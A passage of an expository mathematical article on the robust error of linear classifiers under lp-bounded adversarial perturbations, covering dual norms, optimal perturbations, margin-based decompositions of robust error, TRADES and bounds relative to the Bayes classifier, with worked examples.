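# Robust classification error of linear separators under ℓp-bounded perturbations

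## Linear separators and the worst perturbation of bounded size

A linear separator sorts inputs into two classes by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), such as the pixel intensities of an image or the counts of certain words in an email. The separator has a weight vector w, with one weight for each number, and an offset b. It computes w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b and outputs +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. The points where the result is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line when d = 2 and a plane when d = 3. Each side of the hyperplane is a halfspace, and many authors also call the classifier a halfspace. Logistic regression, the perceptron and the linear support vector machine all produce classifiers of this form, but they choose w and b differently.

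The rule's error rate depends on the probability distribution of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its true label, +1 or −1. Multiplying the weighted sum by the label gives the score y(w·x + b), which is positive when the separator is right and negative when it is wrong. A score of zero counts as an error, whatever the label. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses the same convention, which is convenient because an adversary who can move an input just onto the hyperplane then causes an error. The natural error R₀ is the probability that a new, unaltered input drawn from the distribution has a score of zero or less.

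An adversary who knows w, b, x and y may add to the input a perturbation δ of length at most ε, the perturbation radius. The robust error R_ε is the probability that at least one permitted δ brings the score to zero or below. Because δ = 0 is always permitted, R_ε is never smaller than R₀, and the two are equal at ε = 0.

According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, researchers worked out the first systematic evasions of linear classifiers around 2004–2006, with spam filters as their running example. Most of today's interest comes from neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely perceptible changes to an image could make an otherwise accurate network mislabel it, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and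 Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions is enough to produce them, whereas early guesses had pointed to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Everything turns on what "length at most ε" means, and the usual yardsticks are the ℓp norms. For a finite exponent p ≥ 1,

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

When p = 2, the ℓp norm of a perturbation is its ordinary straight-line length. When p = 1, it is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. As p goes to infinity, it tends to the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, which is the ℓ∞ norm.

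The unit ball of a norm is the set of all perturbations of norm at most 1. In the plane, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square with corners at (±1, ±1), and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). In three dimensions, they are a round ball, a cube and an octahedron, respectively. The diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so for the same ε, an ℓ∞ adversary has the largest set of perturbations to choose from and an ℓ1 adversary the smallest.

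For an image, an ℓ∞ bound lets the adversary change every pixel by up to ε, while an ℓ1 bound limits the total change, which may all be made to one pixel. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, illustrate this on VGG-19, an image-recognition network. As p grows, the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label spreads over all the pixels, and as p falls towards 1 it becomes concentrated in a few. Rotating the coordinate axes preserves ℓ2 lengths but can change other ℓp lengths, so an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ bound only makes sense where the individual coordinates are meaningful, as pixels are.

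### How far the adversary can lower the score

Replace x by x + δ. The score becomes

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w·δ.

The first term on the right is the original score, which the adversary cannot change. The second term does not depend on x, so the adversary solves the same problem at every input with a given label, which is to minimize y w·δ subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. This is why the linear case has a simple answer, whereas for a general classifier the best δ changes from one input to the next.

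Hölder's inequality limits how negative that term can get. Each exponent p has a partner q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so that 2 is its own partner and 1 goes with ∞. For any two vectors,

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p.

The ℓq norm is the dual norm of the ℓp norm. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) uses an equivalent definition, in which the dual norm of w is the largest value of w·v over all v with ‖v‖p ≤ 1. This is the most that a step of ℓp length 1 can increase the weighted sum. Since ‖δ‖p ≤ ε, Hölder's inequality gives y w·δ ≥ −ε‖w‖q, so no permitted perturbation can lower the score by more than ε‖w‖q.

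It remains to find a perturbation that lowers it by exactly that much. Hölder's inequality becomes an equality when |δᵢ|^p is proportional to |wᵢ|^q in every coordinate and the products wᵢδᵢ all have the same sign. For p strictly between 1 and ∞ this forces

δᵢ = −y ε sign(wᵢ) |wᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖q^(q−1).

Because (q − 1)p = q, the p-th powers of the |δᵢ| add up to ε^p, so the perturbation has ℓp norm exactly ε. The terms of w·δ add up to −yε(Σᵢ|wᵢ|^q)/‖w‖q^(q−1), which equals −yε‖w‖q. Since y² = 1, multiplying by y gives y(w·δ) = −ε‖w‖q.

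In the cases that matter most, the optimal attack looks like this:

- For p = 2, δ = −yε w/‖w‖₂. The input moves at right angles to the hyperplane, and coordinates with larger weights move further.
- For p = ∞, δ = −yε sign(w). Every coordinate with a non-zero weight moves by the full ε, and only the sign of its weight matters.
- For p = 1, the whole budget goes into one coordinate j with the largest |w_j|, so δ_j = −yε sign(w_j) and every other entry is zero. If several weights share the largest size, any of them will do.

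The lowest score within reach is therefore

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖q.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, state this identity for every norm exponent from 1 upwards. They also point out that if a loss function used in training never increases as the score rises, the worst loss within the ball is the loss at this lowest score. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses all have this property, so the same perturbation is the worst for each of them.

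### From the score to a distance

The same calculation yields the distance from a point to the hyperplane. To land on the hyperplane, δ must satisfy w·δ = −(w·x + b). By Hölder's inequality it then has length at least |w·x + b|/‖w‖q, and the equality case supplies a δ of exactly that length. So the ℓp distance from x to the hyperplane is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖q.

Franceschi and colleagues prove the formula for all p from 1 to ∞ by growing a small ball centred on x until it first touches the hyperplane. The ball's radius is then the distance. A cube (p = ∞) touches at a corner, where every coordinate has moved by the same amount, and an octahedron (p = 1) touches at a corner where only one coordinate has moved. If some weights are zero or tie in size, a whole edge or face may touch at once, but it always includes a corner. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the hyperplane is tangent to the ball. The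 distance to the halfspace on the far side is the same, because its nearest point lies on its boundary. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) derives this distance by the same use of Hölder's inequality.

Attaching the label gives the signed margin

M = y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖q.

The absolute value of M is the point's ℓp distance to the hyperplane, and M is positive if the point is correctly labelled and negative if it is mislabelled. Doubling both w and b doubles every score but doesn't change the classifier or M, so a large score alone is not evidence of robustness.

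The adversary succeeds when y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖q ≤ 0. Dividing by ‖w‖q turns this into M ≤ ε, and so

R_ε = P(M ≤ ε).

The robust error at radius ε is the probability that M, which is computed from the unperturbed input and its label, is at most ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the natural error. Dividing the range of M at −ε, 0 and ε splits the robust error into parts with different meanings.

The identity assumes that the adversary can choose any point in the ball. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, as in the search that Szegedy and colleagues ran, part of the ball is unavailable, and the true damage can be smaller than the formula gives but never larger.

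### Two examples

For the separator with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the point x = (3, 2) with label +1 has score 9 + 8 − 5 = 12. Its distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the dual norm of w. The dual norms for ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ are ‖w‖∞ = 4, ‖w‖₂ = 5 and ‖w‖₁ = 7, so the distances are 3, 2.4 and about 1.71.

| Norm on the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance to the line | Nearest point reached by the attack |
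|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 3 | (3, −1) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2.4 | (1.56, 0.08) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | (9/7, 2/7) |

Each point in the last column satisfies 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The ℓ1 attack changes only the second coordinate, which has the larger weight, while the ℓ∞ attack lowers both coordinates by 12/7. For ε = 2, an ℓ∞ adversary can move the point to (1, 0), where the score is −2, so the point is an error under ℓ∞. An ℓ2 adversary can lower the score only to 12 − 10 = 2 and an ℓ1 adversary only to 12 − 8 = 4, so the point is not an error under either of those norms. If the true label were −1, M would be negative and the point would be an error under all three norms at every ε.

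*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example of a whole distribution. The inputs are square images with d pixels. Images of class +1 contain one vertical line, and images of class −1 contain one horizontal line. The line pixels have intensity 1 on a background of 0, with a small amount a then added to every pixel in class +1 and subtracted from every pixel in class −1. A separator that adds up all the pixels, divides by √d and subtracts 1 gives every class +1 image a score of √d·a and every class −1 image a score of −√d·a, so its natural error is zero. This separator measures overall brightness and ignores the direction of the line, which is the only thing a person would notice.

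All the weights equal 1/√d, so ‖w‖₂ = 1, and every image lies at ℓ2 distance √d·a from the hyperplane. For 5-by-5 images and a = 0.01, this distance is 0.05, so the robust error is 0 for ε < 0.05 and 1 for ε ≥ 0.05. In the ℓ∞ norm, where ‖w‖₁ = √d = 5, the error jumps from 0 to 1 at ε = 0.01, so changing each pixel by a hundredth of the line's intensity is enough to make the separator misclassify every image. A separator can therefore classify all unaltered data correctly and still have almost no robustness.

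Fawzi and colleagues measure robustness as the average distance to the boundary, ignoring the true labels. This average is easier to bound than R_ε but cannot replace it. Two separators with the same average distance can have very different shares of points within ε of the boundary, and a misclassified point far from the hyperplane raises the average even though it is already an error without any perturbation.

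### The linear explanation

With p = ∞, the adversary lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmd if the weights have average magnitude m. This is the basis of the linear explanation of adversarial examples that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the intensity range, and it would be odd for a classifier to respond to a smaller change in each pixel. A linear score can still change a lot, because it adds up the effects of the changes to all the pixels. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, no pixel changes by more than 5% of the range, but the score falls by 3.92. The ℓ∞ length of the perturbation stays fixed as pixels are added, while its effect on the score can grow in proportion to their number.

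The argument needs a second half. Scores of ordinary inputs are also sums of d terms, and if they grew as fast as εmd, extra dimensions would do no harm. What counts is the size of the score next to ε‖w‖q, in other words the margin M. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) puts the condition that way: for a separator without offset, small adversarial perturbations are possible when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖. (How fast ‖w‖q grows with dimension also depends on the norm.)

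Szegedy and colleagues had already found evidence that a classifier doesn't have to be deep to be vulnerable to small perturbations. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they measured the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero, as the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.062 for a linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each. The linear classifier was no easier to fool than the networks, although its test error was much higher, at 7.4% against about 1.6%.

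Random noise causes far fewer errors than the worst perturbation of the same size. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise nearly five times as large, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same linear classifier erred on only 15.6% of the images. Random noise does less damage because the terms wᵢδᵢ have mixed signs and largely cancel, whereas the adversary gives them all the same sign. For ℓ2 perturbations, Fawzi and colleagues proved that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than adversarial noise, by a factor proportional to √d.

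Whether linearity also explains the weakness of deep networks is disputed. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the linear account "currently generally accepted" and proposed a rival, in which adversarial examples arise because the decision boundary is tilted and lies close to the data. Fawzi and colleagues attribute them to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a bound for a simple synthetic dataset that relates any model's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) returns to the question of whether such perturbations exist for image networks. The dispute does not affect the analysis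 of linear separators, since the formula for R_ε is exact.

### Why one gradient step is enough, and when it is not

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the ℓ∞ attack to any model that has a gradient. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, then moves each input coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.

For a linear separator trained by logistic regression, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), and its gradient with respect to x is −y w times a positive number. Taking the sign of the gradient removes that number, so the step is −yε sign(w), which is the optimal ℓ∞ attack. Although a gradient generally describes a function only near the point where it is computed, this step is optimal for any ε because the score of a linear separator changes at the same rate everywhere.

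Goodfellow and colleagues tested the gradient sign attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after a step with ε = 0.25. Because the attack is optimal for a linear model, 99% is the model's robust error on those images, which means that 99% of them had a signed margin of at most 0.25. A change of a quarter of the intensity range is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that people can still read the digits without difficulty.

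For a neural network the same procedure gives only a lower bound. A toy case with a single input shows what can go wrong. Let the classifier output the sign of

f(x) = 1 − 0.1x − 10 max(0, −x − 0.5),

and take the point x = 0 with label +1 and ε = 1. The slope at 0 is −0.1, so the gradient method steps to the right, where f(1) = 0.9 and the label survives. A step to the left would have reached f(−1) = −3.9. The local slope carried no information about the cliff on the other side, and an evaluator who relied on the gradient step would have declared the point safe.

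*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, uses the distance formula to move to that approximation's hyperplane, and repeats until the label changes. On a linear separator, it reaches the boundary in one step, plus a 2% overshoot to cross it. On networks, it found much smaller perturbations than the gradient sign method did. For the image classifier GoogLeNet, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation relative to the image was 0.0019 with DeepFool and 0.047 with the gradient sign method.

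That factor of about 25 overstates how badly the linear approximation fails. The comparison measured ℓ2 length, and a sign step is generally longer than necessary in ℓ2 even on a linear model. It also used a single ε for the gradient sign method, large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images, while *DeepFool* adjusted the length to each image. A footnote in the same paper gives clearer evidence that the approximation fails, because on some datasets the gradient sign method left some images correctly labelled however large ε became. This cannot happen with a linear separator, because the score falls by ε‖w‖₁ and eventually passes zero for every input.

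### More than two classes

A linear classifier with K classes has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each class k, and it outputs the class with the largest score w_k·x + b_k. The points where the true class y and another class k have equal scores form a hyperplane with weight vector w_y − w_k and offset b_y − b_k. Every pair of classes has such a hyperplane, and the inputs that receive a given label form a convex polyhedron whose faces lie on these hyperplanes.

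The adversary needs only one rival to draw level. For each rival separately the problem is the binary one, so the signed margin becomes the smallest of the pairwise margins:

M = min over k ≠ y of [(w_y − w_k)·x + b_y − b_k] / ‖w_y − w_k‖q.

R_ε = P(M ≤ ε) also holds for this M, with ties still counted as errors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the formula to find the nearest face of the polyhedron. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, use the same pairwise comparison to certify robustness. If the predicted class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than ε times the dual norm of the weight difference, no ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change the prediction.

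The class with the second-highest score on the unperturbed input is not always the one an adversary can reach with the smallest perturbation. Suppose the true class leads one rival by 2 and another by 3, and the dual norms of the weight differences are 1 and 6. The runner-up's hyperplane is then at distance 2 and the third-placed class's at distance 0.5, so an adversary with ε = 1 can cause an error only by pushing towards the third-placed class. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a single δ rarely aligns with the weight vectors of all the classes, so adding up the worst case for each class separately usually overstates what the adversary can do.

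## How the robust error splits into parts

The robust error R_ε = P(M ≤ ε) includes both inputs that the separator misclassifies without an attack and inputs that it misclassifies only under attack. The second group lies within the band, which is the set of points within ℓp distance ε of the hyperplane, on either side. The probability of the band is the band mass B_ε. Since |M| is the distance to the hyperplane, B_ε = P(|M| ≤ ε).

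Every labelled input has a signed margin in one of four ranges:

- M < −ε: the separator mislabels the input, which lies outside the band. The probability of this range is the far error.
- −ε ≤ M ≤ 0: the separator mislabels the input, which lies inside the band.
- 0 < M ≤ ε: the separator labels the input correctly, but the adversary can push it onto the hyperplane. The probability of this range is the boundary error.
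- M > ε: the separator is right, and no permitted perturbation changes that.

The robust error is the probability that M ≤ ε. It splits naturally into two parts in two ways, depending on whether we group the misclassified points inside the band with the other misclassified points or with the rest of the band.

### Natural error plus boundary error

Cut at zero. The event M ≤ ε consists of M ≤ 0 and 0 < M ≤ ε, which cannot both happen, so their probabilities add:

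R_ε = P(M ≤ 0) + P(0 < M ≤ ε) = R₀ + boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues state this identity for arbitrary classifiers and use it as the basis for TRADES, a method for training neural networks to resist attacks. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) uses the same split and describes the boundary error as the share of correctly classified points that a strong adversary might get misclassified. For a linear separator, "might" is too weak because the attack succeeds on every one of these points.

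The boundary error equals R_ε − R₀, so it is exactly the damage that the attack adds.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, read the same term geometrically. They write it as ε times a "nonlocal perimeter" of the region that the classifier labels +1. To compute this perimeter, take the class +1 probability in a strip of width ε just inside the region, add the class −1 probability in a strip just outside it, and divide by ε. The mass of a thin strip divided by its width is roughly the data density added up along the boundary, which is why the word perimeter fits. For a linear separator, it tends to the probability density of M at zero as ε shrinks, provided M has a continuous density there. (They let the adversary move by strictly less than ε, which matters only if some probability sits at distance exactly ε.)

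### Band mass plus far error

Now cut at −ε instead. The event M ≤ ε consists of −ε ≤ M ≤ ε and M < −ε, so

R_ε = P(|M| ≤ ε) + P(M < −ε) = B_ε + far error.

The adversary can ensure an error at any point inside the band, whatever its label. If the separator classifies the point correctly, the adversary can push it across the hyperplane, and if the separator is already wrong, the adversary can leave the point alone. No permitted perturbation reaches the hyperplane from outside the band, so the only errors there are points the separator already misclassified.

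The first term does not depend on the label, because multiplying w·x + b by −1 does not change its absolute value. The condition |M| ≤ ε is therefore equivalent to |w·x + b| ≤ ε‖w‖q. Zhang and colleagues also use this split in the proof of a lemma in their appendix.

Both identities also hold for non-linear classifiers if the band means the points within distance ε of a point that the classifier labels differently. The linear case adds the formula for M, which turns each part into the probability of an interval.

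### The parts for two Gaussian classes

Suppose the labels +1 and −1 are equally likely, and inputs of class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and identity covariance, where ‖μ‖₂ = 2. Take the separator w = μ, b = 0 and an ℓ2 adversary with ε = 0.5. An input is x = yμ + z, with z standard normal noise, so

M = y μ·(yμ + z)/‖μ‖₂ = 2 + y μ·z/‖μ‖₂.

The last term is a standard normal variable, so M is normal with mean 2 and variance 1 for both classes. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the parts are:

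| Part | Range of M | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far error | M < −0.5 | Φ(−2.5) | 0.0062 |
| Mislabelled inside the band | −0.5 ≤ M ≤ 0 | Φ(−2) − Φ(−2.5) | 0.0165 |
| Boundary error | 0 < M ≤ 0.5 | Φ(−1.5) − Φ(−2) | 0.0441 |
| Natural error | M ≤ 0 | Φ(−2) | 0.0228 |
| Band mass | −0.5 ≤ M ≤ 0.5 | Φ(−1.5) − Φ(−2.5) | 0.0606 |
| Robust error | M ≤ 0.5 | Φ(−1.5) | 0.0668 |

Natural error plus boundary error equals the robust error of 0.0668, and so does band mass plus far error, apart from rounding in the last digit. The attack nearly triples the error rate. The separator misclassifies about 27% of the band mass even without the attack.

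### What each split is good for

The natural–boundary split is well suited to measuring how much error an attack adds, because R₀ stays fixed as ε grows and the boundary error accounts for the whole increase. In the band–far split, both terms change, because the widening band takes in misclassified points that used to count as far error.

The band–far split is useful when labels are scarce or unreliable. To estimate B_ε for a given separator, one computes |w·x + b|/‖w‖q for a sample of unlabelled inputs and takes the fraction of values that are at most ε. With 10,000 inputs from the Gaussian example, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.0024. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, make the general point that unlabelled samples can be enough for this part, whereas the natural error needs labelled ones. Because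 B_ε ≤ R_ε whatever the labels are, B_ε is also the natural starting point for lower bounds on the best achievable robust error.

A lower boundary error does not by itself mean that a classifier is more robust. In the Gaussian example, flipping 10% of the labels at random while keeping the inputs and the separator fixed raises the natural error from 0.023 to 0.118 and the robust error from 0.067 to 0.160. The band mass stays at 0.0606, but the boundary error falls from 0.0441 to 0.0413 because fewer points in the band now count as correct.

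The two quantities can also differ by a single factor under an integral. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, study linear separators trained on standard normal inputs whose labels come from a noisy linear rule. In the limit of many dimensions and many training points, their formula for the boundary error under an ℓp attack amounts to

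∫₀^a 2 P(separator correct | ν) g(ν) dν.

Here ν is the input's ℓ2 distance from the hyperplane, g is the standard normal density, a = ε‖w‖q/‖w‖₂ is the ℓ2 distance from the hyperplane to the edge of the band, and the factor of 2 accounts for the two sides of the hyperplane. Replacing the probability of being correct with 1 gives the band mass.

### Names for the band mass

The literature has no settled name for B_ε. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, call it the boundary volume. Yanhang Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, call it the boundary susceptibility probability. Ashtiani and colleagues call it the weight of the "margin area". *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) discusses "prediction change" definitions, which compare the predictions at the perturbed and original inputs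 and so also lead to the band mass. It contrasts them with "corrupted instance" definitions, which compare the prediction at the perturbed input with the original input's true label and so give the robust error.

"Boundary error" refers only to the correctly labelled part of the band. Zhang, Peng and Yang explain this distinction in a remark, but the wording elsewhere is often loose. Vilucchio and colleagues, for instance, describe the boundary error as the probability of lying on or near the decision boundary, which would be the band mass, and then define it correctly in the same sentence. In the Gaussian example, taking that description literally gives 0.0606 instead of 0.0441.

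Confusing these quantities can do harm if someone minimizes the wrong one. If we reverse the Gaussian separator by swapping its +1 and −1 predictions, the band and its mass stay the same. The boundary error drops to 0.0165, because the only points in the band now classified correctly are those that were misclassified before, but the robust error rises to 0.994.

### Bounds from natural error and band mass

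R₀ and B_ε are often the two numbers at hand. They don't determine R_ε, because both count the mislabelled points inside the band. Removing the double count gives

R_ε = R₀ + B_ε − P(−ε ≤ M ≤ 0).

The overlap on the right is at least zero, and it can exceed neither R₀ nor B_ε, since it is part of both. Hence

max(R₀, B_ε) ≤ R_ε ≤ R₀ + B_ε.

Because of the upper bound, Lange and Vasilyan keep both terms small when they learn a classifier. This bound holds with equality when the separator makes no mistakes inside the band, for example when its only errors are outliers deep in the wrong halfspace. The lower bound holds with equality when either every mistake lies in the band or every point in the band is a mistake. In the Gaussian example, the bounds are 0.0606 and 0.0834, and the true value of 0.0668 is closer to the lower bound because most mistakes lie close to the hyperplane.

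The gap between the bounds is the smaller of R₀ and B_ε. A separator with a natural error of 1% therefore has a robust error within one percentage point of its band mass. When both numbers are large, Ashtiani and colleagues prove that they may not determine which classifier has the lowest robust error. Their example is a domain of seven points with two classifiers, each with natural error 1/3 and band mass 1/3. One has robust error 1/3, because all the probability on its mistakes lies in its band. The other has robust error 1/2, because half the probability on its mistakes lies outside its band. Under a second distribution, all the natural errors and band masses stay the same, but the two classifiers' robust errors are swapped.

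Their classifiers are not linear, but linear ones can behave in the same way. If every label is +1, the signed margins of the separators sign(x₁) and sign(x₂) are just the coordinates x₁ and x₂, and a suitable distribution reproduces the same numbers. A learner who knows R₀ and B_ε exactly for every candidate may therefore be unable to pick the most robust one. The learner also needs the overlap, which cannot be measured without labels. A labelled sample removes this obstacle for a fixed linear separator, since one can compute M for each example and count the values up to ε.

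### What TRADES actually penalizes

TRADES sets out from the natural–boundary split, but the term it minimizes belongs to the whole band. Zhang and colleagues need a differentiable objective, so they bound both errors with a surrogate loss φ, such as the hinge loss, that is large when its argument is negative. For the natural error this is the usual training loss φ(y f(x)), where f(x) is the classifier's score. For the boundary error they first drop the condition that the point is correctly labelled, which enlarges the boundary error to the band mass. They then bound the band mass by penalizing any x′ within reach whose score has the opposite sign to that of x. The objective is to minimize the expected value of

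φ(y f(x)) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x) f(x′)/λ),

where a smaller λ puts more weight on robustness. The second term contains no y, and Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled data can therefore help to estimate it.

For a linear separator the inner maximum has a closed form. The worst x′ shifts the score by ε‖w‖q towards zero and possibly beyond, so the product f(x) f(x′) becomes

‖w‖q² |M| (|M| − ε).

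This product is negative for points strictly between the hyperplane and the edge of the band, and positive outside the band. Like the band mass, it depends only on the distance |M|. The product is lowest at |M| = ε/2, so this surrogate, unlike the band mass, has the odd property of penalizing points most heavily halfway into the band rather than at the hyperplane.

In the form that *SORA* (2026) uses as a baseline on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second term, which has weight 6, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images, a measure of how far apart the two probability distributions are. Ten gradient steps approximate the exact maximum. *Robust Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism that the method pulls the two outputs together even when the original prediction is wrong.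 The split into ranges of M shows why this can waste effort. Pushing a misclassified point out of the band on the wrong side lowers the band mass and raises the far error by the same amount, leaving the robust error unchanged. MART, a follow-up method, treats correctly classified and misclassified training examples separately.

The natural–boundary split also helps in reading published results, because the boundary error is natural accuracy minus robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.031. When they raised the robustness weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5, natural accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. The natural error therefore grew by 9.6 percentage points, while the measured boundary error shrank from 64.8 to 31.1 points. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, the same change of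 weight lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point and cut the measured boundary error from 8.3 to 3.5 points. The attack is approximate for a network, so the true boundary errors may be higher.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their bound on classifying 1s versus 3s in MNIST, where it exceeded the robust error by only about 0.006. They take this small gap as evidence that the bound is tight, but the robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice as large.

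### Excess error over the Bayes classifier

Some natural error is unavoidable when the classes overlap. The Bayes classifier predicts the more likely label at every x and has the smallest natural error of all classifiers, written R* here. It is often more informative to ask how far a separator's errors exceed R*. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that, for every classifier and every distribution,

½[(R₀ − R*) + B_ε] ≤ R_ε − R* ≤ (R₀ − R*) + B_ε.

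The excess robust error equals the excess natural error plus the band mass, up to a factor of two. The upper bound follows from subtracting R* from both sides of R_ε ≤ R₀ + B_ε. The lower bound is harder to prove, and its proof goes point by point.

Fix x and let η be the probability that its label is +1. Write Δ = |η − ½|, which is 0 if the label is a fair coin flip and ½ if it is certain. The Bayes classifier errs at x with probability ½ − Δ. A classifier that disagrees with it errs with probability ½ + Δ, an excess of 2Δ. Inside the band the adversary always wins, so the robust error at x is 1 and its excess is 1 − (½ − Δ) = ½ + Δ. That leaves four cases:

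| Position of x | Separator and Bayes classifier | Excess robust error | Excess natural error plus band | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the band | agree | 0 | 0 | – |
| Outside the band | disagree | 2Δ | 2Δ | 1 |
| Inside the band | agree | ½ + Δ | 1 | ½ to 1 |
| Inside the band | disagree | ½ + Δ | 1 + 2Δ | ½ |

In every row, the excess robust error is between half the sum and the whole sum. Averaging over x preserves both inequalities, which proves the theorem.

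The table also shows where the factor of ½ comes from. Where the separator agrees with the Bayes classifier inside the band, the factor comes from label noise. If the label is a coin flip, even the Bayes classifier is wrong half the time, so the adversary can add only ½, but the band mass counts 1. Where they disagree, the sum counts both the natural mistake and the position in the band, although the point can be an error only once. The ratio is then exactly ½ whatever the noise. The upper bound is exact if labels in the band are certain and the separator predicts them correctly.

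Zhang, Peng and Yang work with ℓ2 perturbations inside a unit cube, but the proof uses only the fact that the adversary may leave x unchanged, so it holds for every ℓp norm. They also assign a definite label to every point. If a score of zero always counts as an error instead, the lower bound also requires the hyperplane to have probability zero.

Rearranging the theorem's lower bound gives R_ε ≥ ½(R₀ + B_ε + R*). If R* = 0, this adds nothing to the simpler bound R_ε ≥ max(R₀, B_ε), since the larger of two numbers is never below their average. The theorem's bound helps most when the labels are noisy and the band is thin. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.1 instead of 0.5, it gives R_ε ≥ 0.0282, close to the true value of 0.0287, while the maximum gives only the natural error, 0.0228. At ε = 0.5, the maximum gives the stronger bound, 0.0606 compared with 0.0531 from the theorem.

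In that example, the separator w = μ is the Bayes classifier, so its excess natural error is zero. At ε = 0.5 its excess robust error is 0.0441, within the theorem's limits of 0.0303 and 0.0606. Dividing this error by the band mass gives 0.73, the average probability that the Bayes label is correct inside the band. That probability rises from 0.5 on the hyperplane to 0.88 at the band's edge. Shifting the hyperplane by 1 towards the mean of class −1 gives a worse separator, with natural error 0.0800, band mass 0.1239 and robust error 0.1574. Its excess robust error is 0.1346, within the theorem's limits of 0.0906 and 0.1811.

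A 2019 lemma by Zhang and colleagues gives an exact formula for R_ε − R*. It is the excess natural error from points outside the band plus the probability that a point lies in the band and carries its Bayes label. The second term is at least half the band mass, because the Bayes label is right at least half the time. The 2026 theorem is less precise, but it uses two quantities that can be bounded separately, one of which does not depend on the labels. Zhang, Peng and Yang bound each quantity to derive rates of learning for non-linear classifiers.

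The factor of two also means that the sums do not always determine which of two separators has the lower robust error. If one separator's sum is less than half of the other's, its robust error is certainly lower. When the sums are closer, either separator can have the lower robust error. In the seven-point example, both sums are 2/3, but the robust errors are 1/3 and 1/2.

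## What the band proves about the best possible robust error

For a fixed separator, the band mass is a lower bound on the robust error. Whether the mass near the boundary between the classes also limits how robust any separator can be depends on which separator the band belongs to.

### The argument and its quantifiers

Write R_ε(h) and B_ε(h) for the robust error and band mass of a separator h. The argument runs as follows:

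1. For every separator h, R_ε(h) ≥ B_ε(h), because every point in h's own band is a robust error whatever its label.
2. This also holds for the separator h* that has the smallest robust error. The optimal robust error among linear separators is therefore at least B_ε(h*), the mass in h*'s own band.
3. B_ε(h*) is at least the smallest band mass of any separator, so the optimal robust error is at least that minimum too.

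(If no separator attains the smallest value, the same reasoning works with the infimum.)

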